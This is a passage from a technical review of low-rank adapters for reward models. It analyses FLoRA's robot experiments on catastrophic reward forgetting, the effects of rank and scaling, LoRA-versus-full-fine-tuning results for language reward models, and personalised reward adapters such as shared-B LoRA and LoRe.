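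Marta and colleagues also add the two returns and report that FLoRA's total for Drawer-Close was on average 19.46% higher than the baselines'. Original returns are in the thousands, while no method's average style penalty exceeded 126, so the total almost entirely measures the original task and hides the style deficit.

Catastrophic reward forgetting is clearest in Button-Press. With 200 comparisons, full fine-tuning had an original return of 210, compared with 1044 for FLoRA, and a worse style return. Marta and colleagues explain that a robot whose reward has degraded this far may fail even to reach the button. They also mapped the rewards of states and actions in Drawer-Close and found that, after full fine-tuning, only a narrow region still had a high reward. A policy trained on such a reward learns to avoid the left side but may, for example, push the table from the right instead of closing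 the drawer.

The returns show only that FLoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. Measuring how much FLoRA itself forgot would require the original return of a policy trained on the reward model before adaptation, which the table of results doesn't include.

### Other ways to keep the original reward

Full fine-tuning was the weakest method for retention in most conditions, so beating it is weak evidence that a method retains well. The next table gives the original return followed by the style return for the other methods, at the smaller number of comparisons. The last column shows results for LoRA adapters that Marta and colleagues trained on SURF's extra data.

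| Task | Co-training | SURF | FLoRA + SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-Close | 2432 / −29 | 3506 / −126 | 3945 / −81 |
| Button-Press | 1035 / −4.88 | 738 / −21 | 1284 / −7.9 |
| Button-Press-Wall | 952 / −6.64 | 1258 / −16 | 1557 / −13 |
| Walker | 561 / 826 | 577 / 775 | 721 / 837 |
| Cheetah | 294 / −116 | 226 / −49 | 487 / −32 |
| Quadruped | 123 / 860 | 146 / 863 | 167 / 874 |

SURF retrains all the weights, yet its original return was higher than full fine-tuning's in all 12 conditions. Low-rank adapters are therefore not the only way to reduce forgetting. One likely reason SURF forgets less is that its reward model starts with the old preferences, so many of the labels it generates early on will repeat them.

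FLoRA and SURF were close overall. FLoRA had the higher original return in eight of the 12 conditions, SURF in three, and they tied in one. SURF had the higher style return in seven. The comparison is also less controlled in the three Control Suite tasks, because the listed settings use a different policy network size for SURF.

Co-training, which still trains on the old preferences, did better than full fine-tuning on the original task in 11 of 12 conditions, but worse than FLoRA in 11 of 12. In Drawer-Close with 200 comparisons, it had the lowest return on the original task of any method, even though the old comparisons outnumbered the new ones by 25 to 1. Marta and colleagues don't report how they mixed the two datasets, so the cause is hard to identify. Still, the results suggest that missing old data isn't the only problem with full fine-tuning, because co-training includes that data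 and didn't fix the problem.

The best evidence that the adapters themselves help comes from comparing FLoRA combined with SURF to SURF alone. Both use SURF's data procedure, and they differ mainly in whether training changes the adapters or all the weights. The combination had a higher original return than SURF alone in all 12 conditions and a higher style return in 11. It also had a higher original return than FLoRA alone in every condition. Adapters seem to provide a benefit that extra data doesn't, at least at these training settings.

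Marta and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between each adapted reward and the original in Drawer-Close. This distance is calculated from a correlation between the two rewards, so it can be converted back to that correlation.

| Method | EPIC distance | Correlation with the original reward |
|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 0.216 | 0.91 |
| SURF | 0.257 | 0.87 |
| Co-training | 0.311 | 0.81 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.327 | 0.79 |

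These figures cover one task and have no error bars. FLoRA's reward also stayed closer to the original than full fine-tuning's did, but that could be because FLoRA learned less of the new style. SURF is a more informative baseline because, with 200 comparisons, it learned slightly less of the style than FLoRA did, yet its reward moved further from the original.

### Two physical robots

Marta and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real robots. A program labelled these comparisons as well. The researchers report no difference when they answered the queries themselves, but they didn't recruit independent users.

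The first robot was Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. It had learned to follow a person from any direction, and the new preference was to follow on one particular side. Each method received 100 comparisons. A person then stood at 20 positions in a 3-by-3-metre room, and a trial succeeded if Spot came within half a metre of its goal.

| Measure, 20 trials | FLoRA | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
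|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near-collision rate | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF succeeded in two more trials than FLoRA, which is too small a difference to mean much. But SURF had eight near-collisions and FLoRA had two, with Spot's built-in safety system having to intervene each time. Even that gap could be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

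The gap in success rate between FLoRA and full fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends heavily on the half-metre threshold. Their average distances from the goal differ by only 2 cm, so the robot must often have stopped just beyond the threshold after full fine-tuning. The trials also appear to test only one trained policy per method, so they show how consistently that policy behaved but not how much repeating the training would change the result. They also don't measure the new preference separately, unless the goal position already reflects the preferred side, which Marta and colleagues don't make clear.

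The second robot was a Franka arm that had to close a drawer slowly. Each method received 200 comparisons in simulation and six trials on the real arm.

| Measure, 6 trials | FLoRA | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the drawer moved | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Speed of the arm | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

FLoRA did best on both measures here, although no method closed the drawer completely. Marta and colleagues attribute the incomplete closing to the real drawer's spring, which behaved differently from the simulated one. After full fine-tuning, the arm moved the drawer by only half a millimetre, so we can't tell from its moderate speed whether it would close a drawer gently.

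### Changing the rank

All of these results use rank 16 and an effective scale of 1. Marta and colleagues ran two more experiments on Cheetah, each with five seeds, to test whether those choices matter.

In one experiment, the FLoRA paper tests ranks 2, 8, 16 and 32. It describes style adaptation as "quite resilient to changes in rank" and reports that FLoRA remained competitive with the other methods at every rank. It presents the results as training curves, without a table of final returns, so variation between seeds could hide a moderate effect of rank.

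Cheetah is a mild test of rank because its style reward increases linearly with a single quantity, head height, and a small change to the network may be enough to capture that. A higher rank could help with a preference such as "move slowly near people but quickly elsewhere", which requires different adjustments in different situations.

The networks are also small. In the standard version of the task, the reward model's input has 23 numbers, 17 describing the robot and 6 describing its action. The correction to the first layer can therefore have a rank of at most 23, even if the adapter's nominal rank is higher. Even at rank 2, the lowest rank, the adapters in one network have about 2,600 trainable parameters, or 52 for each label in the larger Cheetah dataset, so they could easily overfit.

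It is also unclear whether Marta and colleagues kept the scaling factor α at 16 in every run or set it to match each rank. Their code doesn't show which they did.

The published program takes rank and α as separate settings, both 16 in the example, but its scripts cover only Walker, so they don't show how α was set for Cheetah. If α stayed at 16, the effective scale changed with rank. If α matched the rank, the effective scale was always 1, though the early updates would still have grown with rank. Either way, the result is reassuring for someone choosing a rank for a task like Cheetah, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

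### Changing the weight of the adapter

In the other Cheetah experiment, Marta and colleagues trained adapters with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They label the weight α in the figure and α/r in the text. The text is more likely to be right, because a weight of 1 would then match their main experiments. If the values were α, the largest effective scale at rank 16 would be only 1/16.

A higher weight produced more of the new style but a lower return on the original task. Marta and colleagues conclude that users can control this balance with α. This is the most direct evidence so far that scaling affects both how well a reward model learns new preferences and how well it keeps old ones.

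This fits the theory, because FLoRA trains for a limited number of passes over the data, which may be too few for the optimiser to cancel out a lower weight.

It is unclear how far the result extends. At a weight of 0, the adapter does nothing and the robot learns the original task, so that setting was bound to favour the original return. Only two settings lie between no adaptation and the default. Marta and colleagues tried no weights above 1, where forgetting might become severe or the new style might stop improving. They also didn't test different weights at different ranks, so the best weight at rank 16 may not be the best at rank 2. They set each weight before training and didn't test whether users could get the same control by rescaling a finished adapter, which would take much less computation.

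### New labels that repeat the old preference

The labels make retention easier than it might be in practice. Marta and colleagues explain in an appendix that the labelling program added the original reward to the style reward, so the new comparisons also contain information about the original task.

Suppose one segment shows the arm closing the drawer from the left, with an original reward of 40 and a style penalty of 3. Another shows the arm waiting on the right, with an original reward of 5 and no penalty. The program picks the first segment because its total is higher (37 versus 5), and this label trains the reward model to keep rewarding drawer closing. A user asked only about the side would choose the second segment.

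In the arm tasks, the original reward probably determined most of the labels. In Drawer-Close, the original returns differ between methods by more than 1,000 points, while the style returns differ by at most about 100. Unless Marta and colleagues rescaled the two rewards before adding them, which they don't mention, many of the "new" preferences largely repeated the old one.

The returns support this. In all six tasks, every method's original return was higher with the larger set of new comparisons than with the smaller one (24 increases out of 24). If the labels had been about style alone, adding more of them probably wouldn't have made a robot better at pressing a button. Some of the improvement could also come from the larger datasets being less vulnerable to individual wrong labels.

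The comparison between methods is still fair because they all learned from the same kind of label. But the results apply to users who judge the whole behaviour, including whether the robot did its job. If users judged only the new style, FLoRA and full fine-tuning might both forget more, and the gap between them could be larger or smaller.

### Was full fine-tuning too aggressive?

Full fine-tuning may also have done badly because it changed the weights too much. Marta and colleagues list the same learning rate, 0.0003, for all their reward models, but the same learning rate doesn't produce the same change in a layer under full fine-tuning as it does under LoRA.

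With Adam, the first step of full fine-tuning changes each weight by about the learning rate, η. In LoRA, the first step changes each entry of B by about η, and the effect on the layer then depends on A. Suppose the layer has 256 inputs and the entries of A have a standard deviation of 1/16, a common choice for a layer of that width. At rank 16 and an effective scale of 1, the typical change to each weight is

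η × √16 × 1/16 = η/4

The adapter's first update is then about a quarter of the size of the full one. This is only a rough estimate, because Marta and colleagues don't report the standard deviation they used and the ratio can change during training. But it shows that FLoRA could have retained more of the original reward because its updates were smaller, with its low rank contributing little. That explanation would also fit FLoRA's weaker style returns with few comparisons.

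The number of passes over the data supports the same conclusion. The shared settings list 200 passes for the initial set of labels, and 50 for each later update in the Control Suite tasks. If the first figure applies to adaptation as well as to pretraining, a Cheetah model with a total of 20 comparisons makes 200 passes over the first two comparisons. With 10% of labels wrong, a network whose weights are all trainable could easily memorise a mistake.

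The obvious control is full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data. Since α acts much like a learning rate under Adam, lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning might protect the original task just as lowering α does. Other useful controls are stopping training when accuracy on held-out preferences stops improving, or penalising distance from the original weights. *STAR*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, uses regularisation to address reward models that overfit a small set of preferences, so methods of this type exist for robots. Without such a comparison, FLoRA's results show only that its adapters beat one particular way of training all the weights.

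### Later work on frozen rewards

Nobody appears to have published a replication of FLoRA. Marta and colleagues released pretrained reward models only for Walker, so anyone repeating the rank and weight experiments on Cheetah would first have to train a new one.

The closest later work keeps the old reward fixed but doesn't use LoRA. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with an existing reward r⁰ and train a separate network r′ on preferences. The robot learns from the sum:

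r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The existing reward can be a formula written by an engineer, code written by a language model, or a network trained on demonstrations. The new network has three layers of 256 units and no low-rank restriction. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the correction at each step. The optimiser can't get around this limit by making the weights larger, as it can with α.

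On a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues compared the residual model with fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations. Fine-tuning levelled off at a 20% success rate, while the residual model reached 100%. This resembles Marta and colleagues' result, but the cause seems to be different. The reward from demonstrations had been trained with a different loss, and when Cao and colleagues switched to the preference loss, its gradient fell almost to zero. The fine-tuned model therefore stopped learning, whereas catastrophic reward forgetting happens when a model learns the new preferences too narrowly. They also didn't test whether their models kept any old preferences.

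Their experiment shows that a frozen reward can be useful without any limit on the rank of the correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly learns an additive correction to a human-written reward. Some of FLoRA's advantage may also come from keeping the old network in place, and training a full-rank correction beside the frozen weights would help test this.

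Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels in the button task, the same error rate used in FLoRA. With these errors, a method that learned its reward from preferences alone succeeded 16.0% of the time. Adding a fixed reward based on distances raised this to 98.8%, but a fixed reward learned from demonstrations raised it only to 46.5%. Errors at this rate can thus do serious damage, and how much a fixed reward helps depends on its quality.

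Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the distance formula, which made the fixed reward exactly wrong. A robot trained on that reward alone couldn't learn the task. With the residual network, it reached a 100% success rate, because the network learned to cancel the fixed reward and replace it with the opposite preference. That was the desired outcome here, but the network could also cancel an old preference that the user wanted to keep.

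## Rank comparisons in language reward models trained on one preference set

The robot experiments tested rank on one small network with at most 50 preference labels. Researchers have trained language reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons, with ranks from 1 to 256. When they compared ranks directly, rank had little clear effect on how well a model learned the preferences. These experiments provide almost no evidence about how rank affects keeping old preferences, because they usually start from a language model that has never been trained as a reward model.

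### From language model to reward model

The scoring layer on top of a language reward model is new, so it has no useful weights to freeze. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a common setup where a LoRA adapter adjusts the language model while ordinary training adjusts the whole scoring layer. An adapter would not reduce the number of trained weights in the scoring layer, because that layer is a single row of a few thousand weights.

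If someone later adapts the reward model to new preferences and trains the scoring layer in full again, switching off the adapter no longer restores the old reward. The engineer also needs a copy of the old scoring layer, which is only a few thousand numbers and takes almost no space to store.

Sidahmed and colleagues adapted only the language model's attention matrices, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens. They don't describe how they trained the scoring layer. After training, they added each adapter's correction to its frozen matrix, so the merged model has the same structure as a fully fine-tuned one and runs at the same speed.

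A rank of 1 is less restrictive here than it sounds, because every adapted matrix gets its own correction. In a model with 32 layers and four 4096 × 4096 attention matrices per layer, rank-1 adapters would make 128 separate corrections with about a million trainable parameters. A dataset of 42,000 comparisons would leave about 25 parameters per comparison.

The loss is usually the Bradley–Terry loss. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) modified it in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* by penalising average rewards that drifted away from zero and by using label smoothing, which treats each label as having a 5% chance of being wrong. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94, where the model gives the labelled preference a 95% probability, and rises beyond it. Smoothing therefore removes one of the pressures that make an adapter's correction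 grow during long training.

### Google's comparison of ranks 1 to 32

Sidahmed and colleagues, a team at Google, made an early systematic comparison of ranks for language reward models. They used three sizes of the language model PaLM 2, called XXS, XS and S, and the vision-language model Gemini Pro. Each reward model learned from one dataset:

- **Harmlessness:** 42,000 comparisons of chatbot responses to people who were trying to provoke harmful ones.
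- **Helpfulness:** about 386,000 comparisons of answers on Reddit, with preferences inferred from votes and posting times.
- **Summaries:** 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.
- **Phone control:** demonstrations of people carrying out tasks in Android apps.
- **Visual questions:** questions about images, with human answers.

The table gives accuracy on held-out data for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three PaLM models.

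| Training method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |

All 16 LoRA results were within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning. LoRA did better at ranks 4 and 8 on harmlessness and at rank 4 on summaries, and worse in every other case. Gemini Pro, which answered the visual questions, was less accurate with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, by between 0.6 points (at rank 4) and 1.2 points (at rank 32).

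Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA gets closer to full fine-tuning as models grow, though this holds better for the text datasets than for phone control. In the smallest model, XXS, rank 8 was 0.9 points behind full fine-tuning on both harmlessness and helpfulness, while rank 4 was 2.4 points behind on helpfulness and 2.2 on summaries. On phone control, however, LoRA beat full fine-tuning in the same model, by 1.4 points at rank 4 and 2.7 at rank 8.

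LoRA used less memory and trained faster than full fine-tuning, and rank made little difference to either. On the text and phone datasets, it needed 43% to 56% of the peak memory and trained 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. On the visual questions, it needed 74% of the memory and trained 1.15 times as fast. Most of the memory reduction comes from the optimiser, which stores extra numbers for every parameter it trains. Even at rank 32, the adapters made up less than 1% of the model, so lowering the rank would free very little memory.

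Rank seemed to matter more when the team used LoRA for the policy, the language model that produces the responses. On phone control, a judge model rated 77.7% of the policy's actions as correct at rank 1, the same share as before reinforcement learning, and 86.4% at rank 16. Scoring a response may need a simpler correction than producing one, but this is uncertain because the policies for the other tasks showed smaller and less regular differences between ranks.

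### Why these figures do not identify a best rank

Accuracy is highest at rank 8 for harmlessness, at rank 4 for helpfulness, summaries and visual questions, and at rank 16 for phone control. It rises steadily with rank only on phone control. If rank had no effect and the four accuracies for each dataset were in random order, at least one of the four PaLM 2 S columns would still rise steadily about 16% of the time.

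Ranks 4 and 8 beat ranks 1 and 16 on harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries, but this could easily be chance. A Friedman test, which checks whether some ranks consistently place higher across datasets, gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the four columns.

Some of that chance comes from the choice of test pairs. An accuracy of 77% measured on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.9 points. The helpfulness test set has 18,409 pairs. If the team used all of them, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the 1.3-point gap between ranks 1 and 4 is probably not due to the choice of test pairs alone.

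Training is also random, since each run starts from different values in the matrix A and sees the data in a different order. Sidahmed and colleagues give one figure for each configuration, without repeated runs or error bars, so it is unclear whether training rank 8 again on harmlessness would give 79% or 76%. The results make a very large effect of rank unlikely on these datasets, but noise could hide a real difference of one or two points.

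The learning rate may explain part of the pattern. The team doesn't report the scaling factor α, so the effective scale at each rank is unknown. But on helpfulness and phone control, they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, which can make up for a change in effective scale. The best rate was lowest at rank 16 on both, falling from 0.0001 at rank 1 to 0.00002 on helpfulness and from 0.0002 to 0.00005 on phone control. One would expect this if the effective scale stayed constant, because a higher-rank adapter would then change the layer more at each step.

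The team reports only one best learning rate for all LoRA models on harmlessness and summaries, the two datasets on which rank 16 did worst. A rate that suited ranks 4 and 8 may have been too high for rank 16, in which case the drop reflects the step size and not the added capacity.

In the same tuning, full fine-tuning worked best with a learning rate of 0.00001 on both harmlessness and summaries, while LoRA's best rate was 20 times higher on harmlessness and 10 times higher on summaries. Marta and colleagues used the same rate for both methods in their robot experiments. Their networks were far smaller, so the ratio may not carry over, but the difference adds to the suspicion that their full fine-tuning was too aggressive.

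Early stopping could also hide an effect of rank. On harmlessness, the team trained for 5,000 steps of 128 comparisons, or about 15 passes over the data, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. If higher ranks started to overfit sooner, this selection would discard the overfitted checkpoints, and the final accuracies would look alike. Selecting checkpoints this way is sensible in practice, but it means the comparison can't show which ranks can be trained for a long time without overfitting.

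### Comparisons from 2025

More recent work tests stronger models on public benchmarks but reports less about rank. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained models with 150 million and 400 million parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 preference pairs. Each model takes both responses as input and fills in a blank with the number of the better one, rather than scoring each response separately.

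Pan used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies the low-rank update to the direction. An automated search varied the rank together with the learning rate, the number of frozen layers and the wording of the instruction. The best models for reasoning used DoRA at rank 128, and the larger one reached 91.2% accuracy. The best models for chat and safety used no adapter, but some of their lower layers were frozen.

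Pan reports that DoRA was significantly better than full-rank training on reasoning, but doesn't give the size of the gain or the results at other ranks. This kind of search finds a good combination of settings but doesn't isolate the contribution of each. Rank 128 is also not very low for such a small model. For a 1024 × 1024 matrix, a size found in the larger model, an ordinary rank-128 adapter has a quarter as many trainable parameters as the full matrix.

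In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more directly, although at only one rank. They trained six language models both ways on the same set of about 4,000 examples, using rank 64 and α = 128 for LoRA. The resulting reward models are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning and then give a score or pick a response. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, mathematics, code and safety.

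| Language model | Before training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 79.3% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 76.1% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 61.4% | 73.0% |

For the first four models, full fine-tuning and LoRA differed by less than a point. For Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning improved accuracy by 14.1 points and LoRA by only 2.5. On RewardBench, LoRA also fell furthest behind on Qwen2.5-7B, by 7.2 points, and was no more than 1.5 points behind on any other model.

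Rank 64 may have been too low for Qwen2.5-7B because this model had more to learn. The other five models already produced long chains of reasoning, but Qwen2.5-7B had to learn this from the training examples.

The learning rate is another possible cause. Anugraha and colleagues list a single rate, 0.00001, for all their models. In Google's harmlessness experiments, full fine-tuning worked best at that rate, but LoRA needed one 20 times higher. The LoRA models that Anugraha and colleagues trained may therefore have learned too slowly.

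If slow learning fully explained the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, longer training should have narrowed it. Anugraha and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model again with both methods on about 14,000 examples, using about three and a half times as many updates. LoRA reached 79.2% and full fine-tuning 82.4%, still a gap of 3.2 points. However, the larger dataset also contained easier examples, and more updates at a low learning rate aren't equivalent to a higher rate. A run at rank 64 with a higher learning rate, and another at a higher rank with the same effective scale, would help distinguish the effect of slow learning from that of limited rank.

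### How researchers choose a rank

Many reward-model projects use LoRA as a tool and never compare ranks. Their settings differ widely.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) used rank 32 and α = 32 for reward models trained on safety preferences and called this a "standard" configuration. It searched over learning rates and batch sizes but kept the rank fixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose rank 256 so that their adapters would approximate full fine-tuning, without testing whether they did. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, used rank 16 for models that predict how close an agent is to its goal. They cited the risk of forgetting as a reason to use LoRA but didn't test whether LoRA reduced it.

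| Work | Rank | α | Effective scale | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 16 | 32 | 2 | Less forgetting |
| *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* | 32 | 32 | 1 | Standard practice |
| Anugraha and colleagues | 64 | 128 | 2 | None given |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 256 | 512 | 2 | Similarity to full fine-tuning |

Three of the four set α to twice the rank, so their effective scale doesn't shrink as the rank rises. By the estimate used for the robot adapters, the first Adam step would change a layer four times as much at rank 256 as at rank 16, given the same learning rate. Copying one of these settings therefore means choosing a step size as well as a capacity.

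The same rank can also produce adapters of different relative sizes within one project. Hollinsworth and colleagues used rank 256 for Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. For a square matrix as wide as the smallest model (2,048), the adapter has 25% as many parameters as the matrix. At the largest model's width (16,384), it has 3%. The adapters might still approximate full fine-tuning at both sizes, since a larger model doesn't necessarily need a higher-rank correction. But if they don't, the approximation could get worse with scale and affect the trends the project set out to measure.

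Google's results give some support for modest ranks, since even rank 1 came within 2.3 points of full fine-tuning on every PaLM 2 S dataset. The team didn't measure forgetting, so the results don't show whether a low rank helps prevent it.

### Accuracy on one dataset and retention

Google's team trained a separate reward model for each dataset. A retention experiment on the same data would instead train a model on harmlessness, adapt it to helpfulness at several ranks, and then retest it on the harmlessness pairs. Models adapted at two different ranks could reach the same helpfulness accuracy but reverse very different numbers of harmlessness pairs.

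Testing a reward model on an unfamiliar domain doesn't fill this gap. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on each of five text environments, such as household tasks and online shopping, and measured the EPIC distance between its rewards and the true ones. In their reported figures, the distance averaged 0.29 in the training environment and 0.60 in the other four, not far below the 0.71 expected for uncorrelated rewards. But these models had never learned the other environments, so their errors there show poor generalisation, not forgetting.

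Pan trained one 400-million-parameter model on chat, reasoning and safety preferences together, and it scored 8 to 15 points lower in each area than a model trained for that area alone. The preferences may have competed for the same weights, but the models' settings also differed. For example, the reasoning model used DoRA and the combined model didn't.

The closest evidence on retention in these studies comes from language models that could already judge responses before reward training. Qwen3-4B correctly judged whether a news summary was faithful 75.9% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 66.7% after Anugraha and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on their larger dataset. Qwen3-8B fell from 72.5% to 65.8%. Reward training can therefore worsen a model's judgement even when the model has had no earlier reward training.

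Their RM-Bench results allow a small comparison of this kind of damage under LoRA and full fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B started with 76.4% accuracy on chat. After training on the smaller dataset, it had 74.6% with LoRA and 74.0% with full fine-tuning, a difference too small to favour either. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 73.4%, then fell to 71.4% with LoRA but rose to 74.9% with full fine-tuning. All the LoRA models used rank 64, so these results can't show whether a lower rank would have preserved more.

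## Studies that keep several reward adapters on one base model

An engineer can freeze a base model and train a separate adapter for each person, group or dataset, rather than repeatedly retraining one adapter. Training a new adapter can't overwrite an old preference because it doesn't change the weights that produce the old scores. Switching back to the old adapter restores the old reward exactly, whatever the new adapter's rank and scaling factor.

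This protection has drawbacks. The system must identify whose preferences apply before it can score anything, and each adapter learns only from its own person's comparisons. Storage also grows with the number of people. In a model with 32 layers, rank-32 adapters on two 4096 × 4096 matrices per layer have 16.8 million parameters, or about 34 MB at two bytes each. Adapters for a thousand people would take about 34 GB.

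With separate adapters, the engineer also has to decide how to combine two sets of preferences when both apply, as when a robot should close the drawer and do so from the right. One option is to average the original and adapted scores. For a linear reward, this is the same as halving the finished adapter's scale, which restored the old order in the two-input example from the theory section. The engineer still has to choose how much weight to give each reward, so the trade-off between old and new preferences remains.

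### Sharing half of each adapter

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, address the shortage of data per person by sharing one of LoRA's two matrices. Leaving out the scaling factor, the weights for person i are

Wᵢ = W₀ + BAᵢ

Everyone shares B, which determines the output directions in which a correction can change the layer, while each person has their own Aᵢ, which determines the inputs that trigger the correction. Earlier multi-task methods shared A instead, because trained A matrices are more similar across tasks than trained B matrices. When Liu and colleagues tried both, sharing B gave higher accuracy for every person and on both of their language models.

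In a 4096 × 4096 layer at rank 32, five separate adapters have 1.31 million parameters, and five that share B have 0.79 million. Sharing B saves less than half the parameters in a square layer, however many people there are, because each person still needs their own Aᵢ.

Sharing the matrix B also weakens the protection against forgetting. If a sixth person joins and training updates B again, the first five people's corrections change even though their own matrices stay the same. Doubling B would double every old correction, just as doubling α would. In the two-input example, an old adapter's update would grow from 1.5 to 3 and reverse a pair that the adapter used to rank correctly.

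Freezing B before adding the sixth person avoids this, but that person's correction can then use only the 32 output directions learned for the first five. Liu and colleagues trained all their users together, so their experiments don't show how either choice would work.

### How much data sharing might save

Liu and colleagues also derive how many comparisons each person must supply for the resulting policies to be close to the best ones. For a d × k layer, rank r and N people, this number grows with the quantities below. The middle row follows from their measure of the complexity of each set of reward models.

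| Method | Requirement per person grows with | Value for d = k = 4096, r = 32, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | dk | 16.8 million |
| Separate adapters | r(d + k) | 262,144 |
| Adapters sharing B | r(d/N + k) | 157,286 |

The result leaves its constants unspecified, so the values are not numbers of comparisons. They are also upper limits, so they don't prove that full fine-tuning needs a hundred times as much data. Even with thousands of people, the last value falls only to about 131,000, because each Aᵢ still depends on one person's data. Liu and colleagues state that the requirement grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, but the square root in their theorem implies 1/ε².

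The result assumes that rewards change smoothly with the weights, that the model class contains everyone's true reward and that training finds the best fit to the data. It also works well only if people's preferences are similar enough. If each person's ideal correction to the layer is placed side by side in one matrix, a shared B of rank r can capture at most r of that matrix's directions. The theorem includes an error for the remaining directions, which more data can't remove. Someone with unusual preferences can have a further error of their own.

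A higher rank reduces the part that B misses but adds parameters. The bound also divides by the strength of the weakest direction that B has to capture, so it becomes useless if the rank exceeds the number of directions that people share. This is a reason to match the rank to the diversity of the users. The theorem covers people whose data are all available at the same time, so it provides no evidence on whether a low rank protects earlier preferences.

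### Five annotators

Liu and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of Reddit summaries from the five people who had labelled the most. Each person supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. In every experiment, the adapters had rank 32 and α = 16, which gives an effective scale of 0.5.

One baseline trained a single global adapter on everyone's comparisons, and another trained five local adapters separately. A third, from earlier work, shared the first 70% of the model's layers and personalised the rest. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of their method. One trained personal matrices from the start, while the other two trained a global adapter first, one for 0.3 of the 3 passes over the data and the other for 2.

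The version with the short global phase scored highest on Llama-3 8B, at 74.65%, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. On GPT-J 6B, the version with the long global phase scored highest, at 66.93% compared with 66.13%. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points, and picking the best of three versions slightly favours the new method. Sharing B probably helps a little on this dataset, but the gain on GPT-J could easily be chance.

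The version with the long global phase is close to a retention experiment, because it trains on pooled preferences and then on one person's. Testing each finished adapter on the other four people's comparisons would show how much the personal phase had worsened its predictions for them. Liu and colleagues report only how well each adapter predicts the choices of the person it was tuned for.

### Low-rank rewards instead of low-rank updates

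"Low-rank" means something else in the work of Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. Picture a table with one row per person and one column per response, where each entry is that person's reward for that response. LoRe assumes that this table has low rank, so that a few basic reward functions can account for everyone's rewards. A person's reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · R(x, y)

where R gives a response y to a prompt x several basic scores, and wᵢ contains that person's weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. In the experiments, Bose and colleagues froze an existing reward model and trained a linear layer on its internal representation to produce the basic scores. For a new person, they froze that layer too and learned only the weights. With ten basic scores, a person takes up ten numbers of storage instead of millions.

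Adding someone this way leaves everyone else's reward unchanged, but it limits what the newcomer can prefer. If every basic function scores a closed drawer higher than an open one, no set of weights can represent a person who wants the drawer open. Even a rank-1 adapter could learn that preference, since it can reverse the sign of the final layer.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. The table compares it with a single reward for everyone, also trained as a linear layer on the frozen model. The accuracies are for people whose comparisons LoRe did not use to learn the basic functions.

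| Dataset | New people | Comparisons per new person | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated. Each user's reward is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes, so the first row is an easy test. The other two rows use data from real people. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot conversations by participants from 75 countries, and the 10-point gain there from about four comparisons per participant is much stronger evidence that people's rewards share a simple structure.

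These accuracies measure how well LoRe learns a newcomer's preferences. LoRe retains earlier people's preferences because the layer is frozen, and would do so even if its accuracy for the newcomer were poor. This would no longer hold if engineers retrained the basic functions to suit people they didn't fit.

### Several adapters for the same preferences

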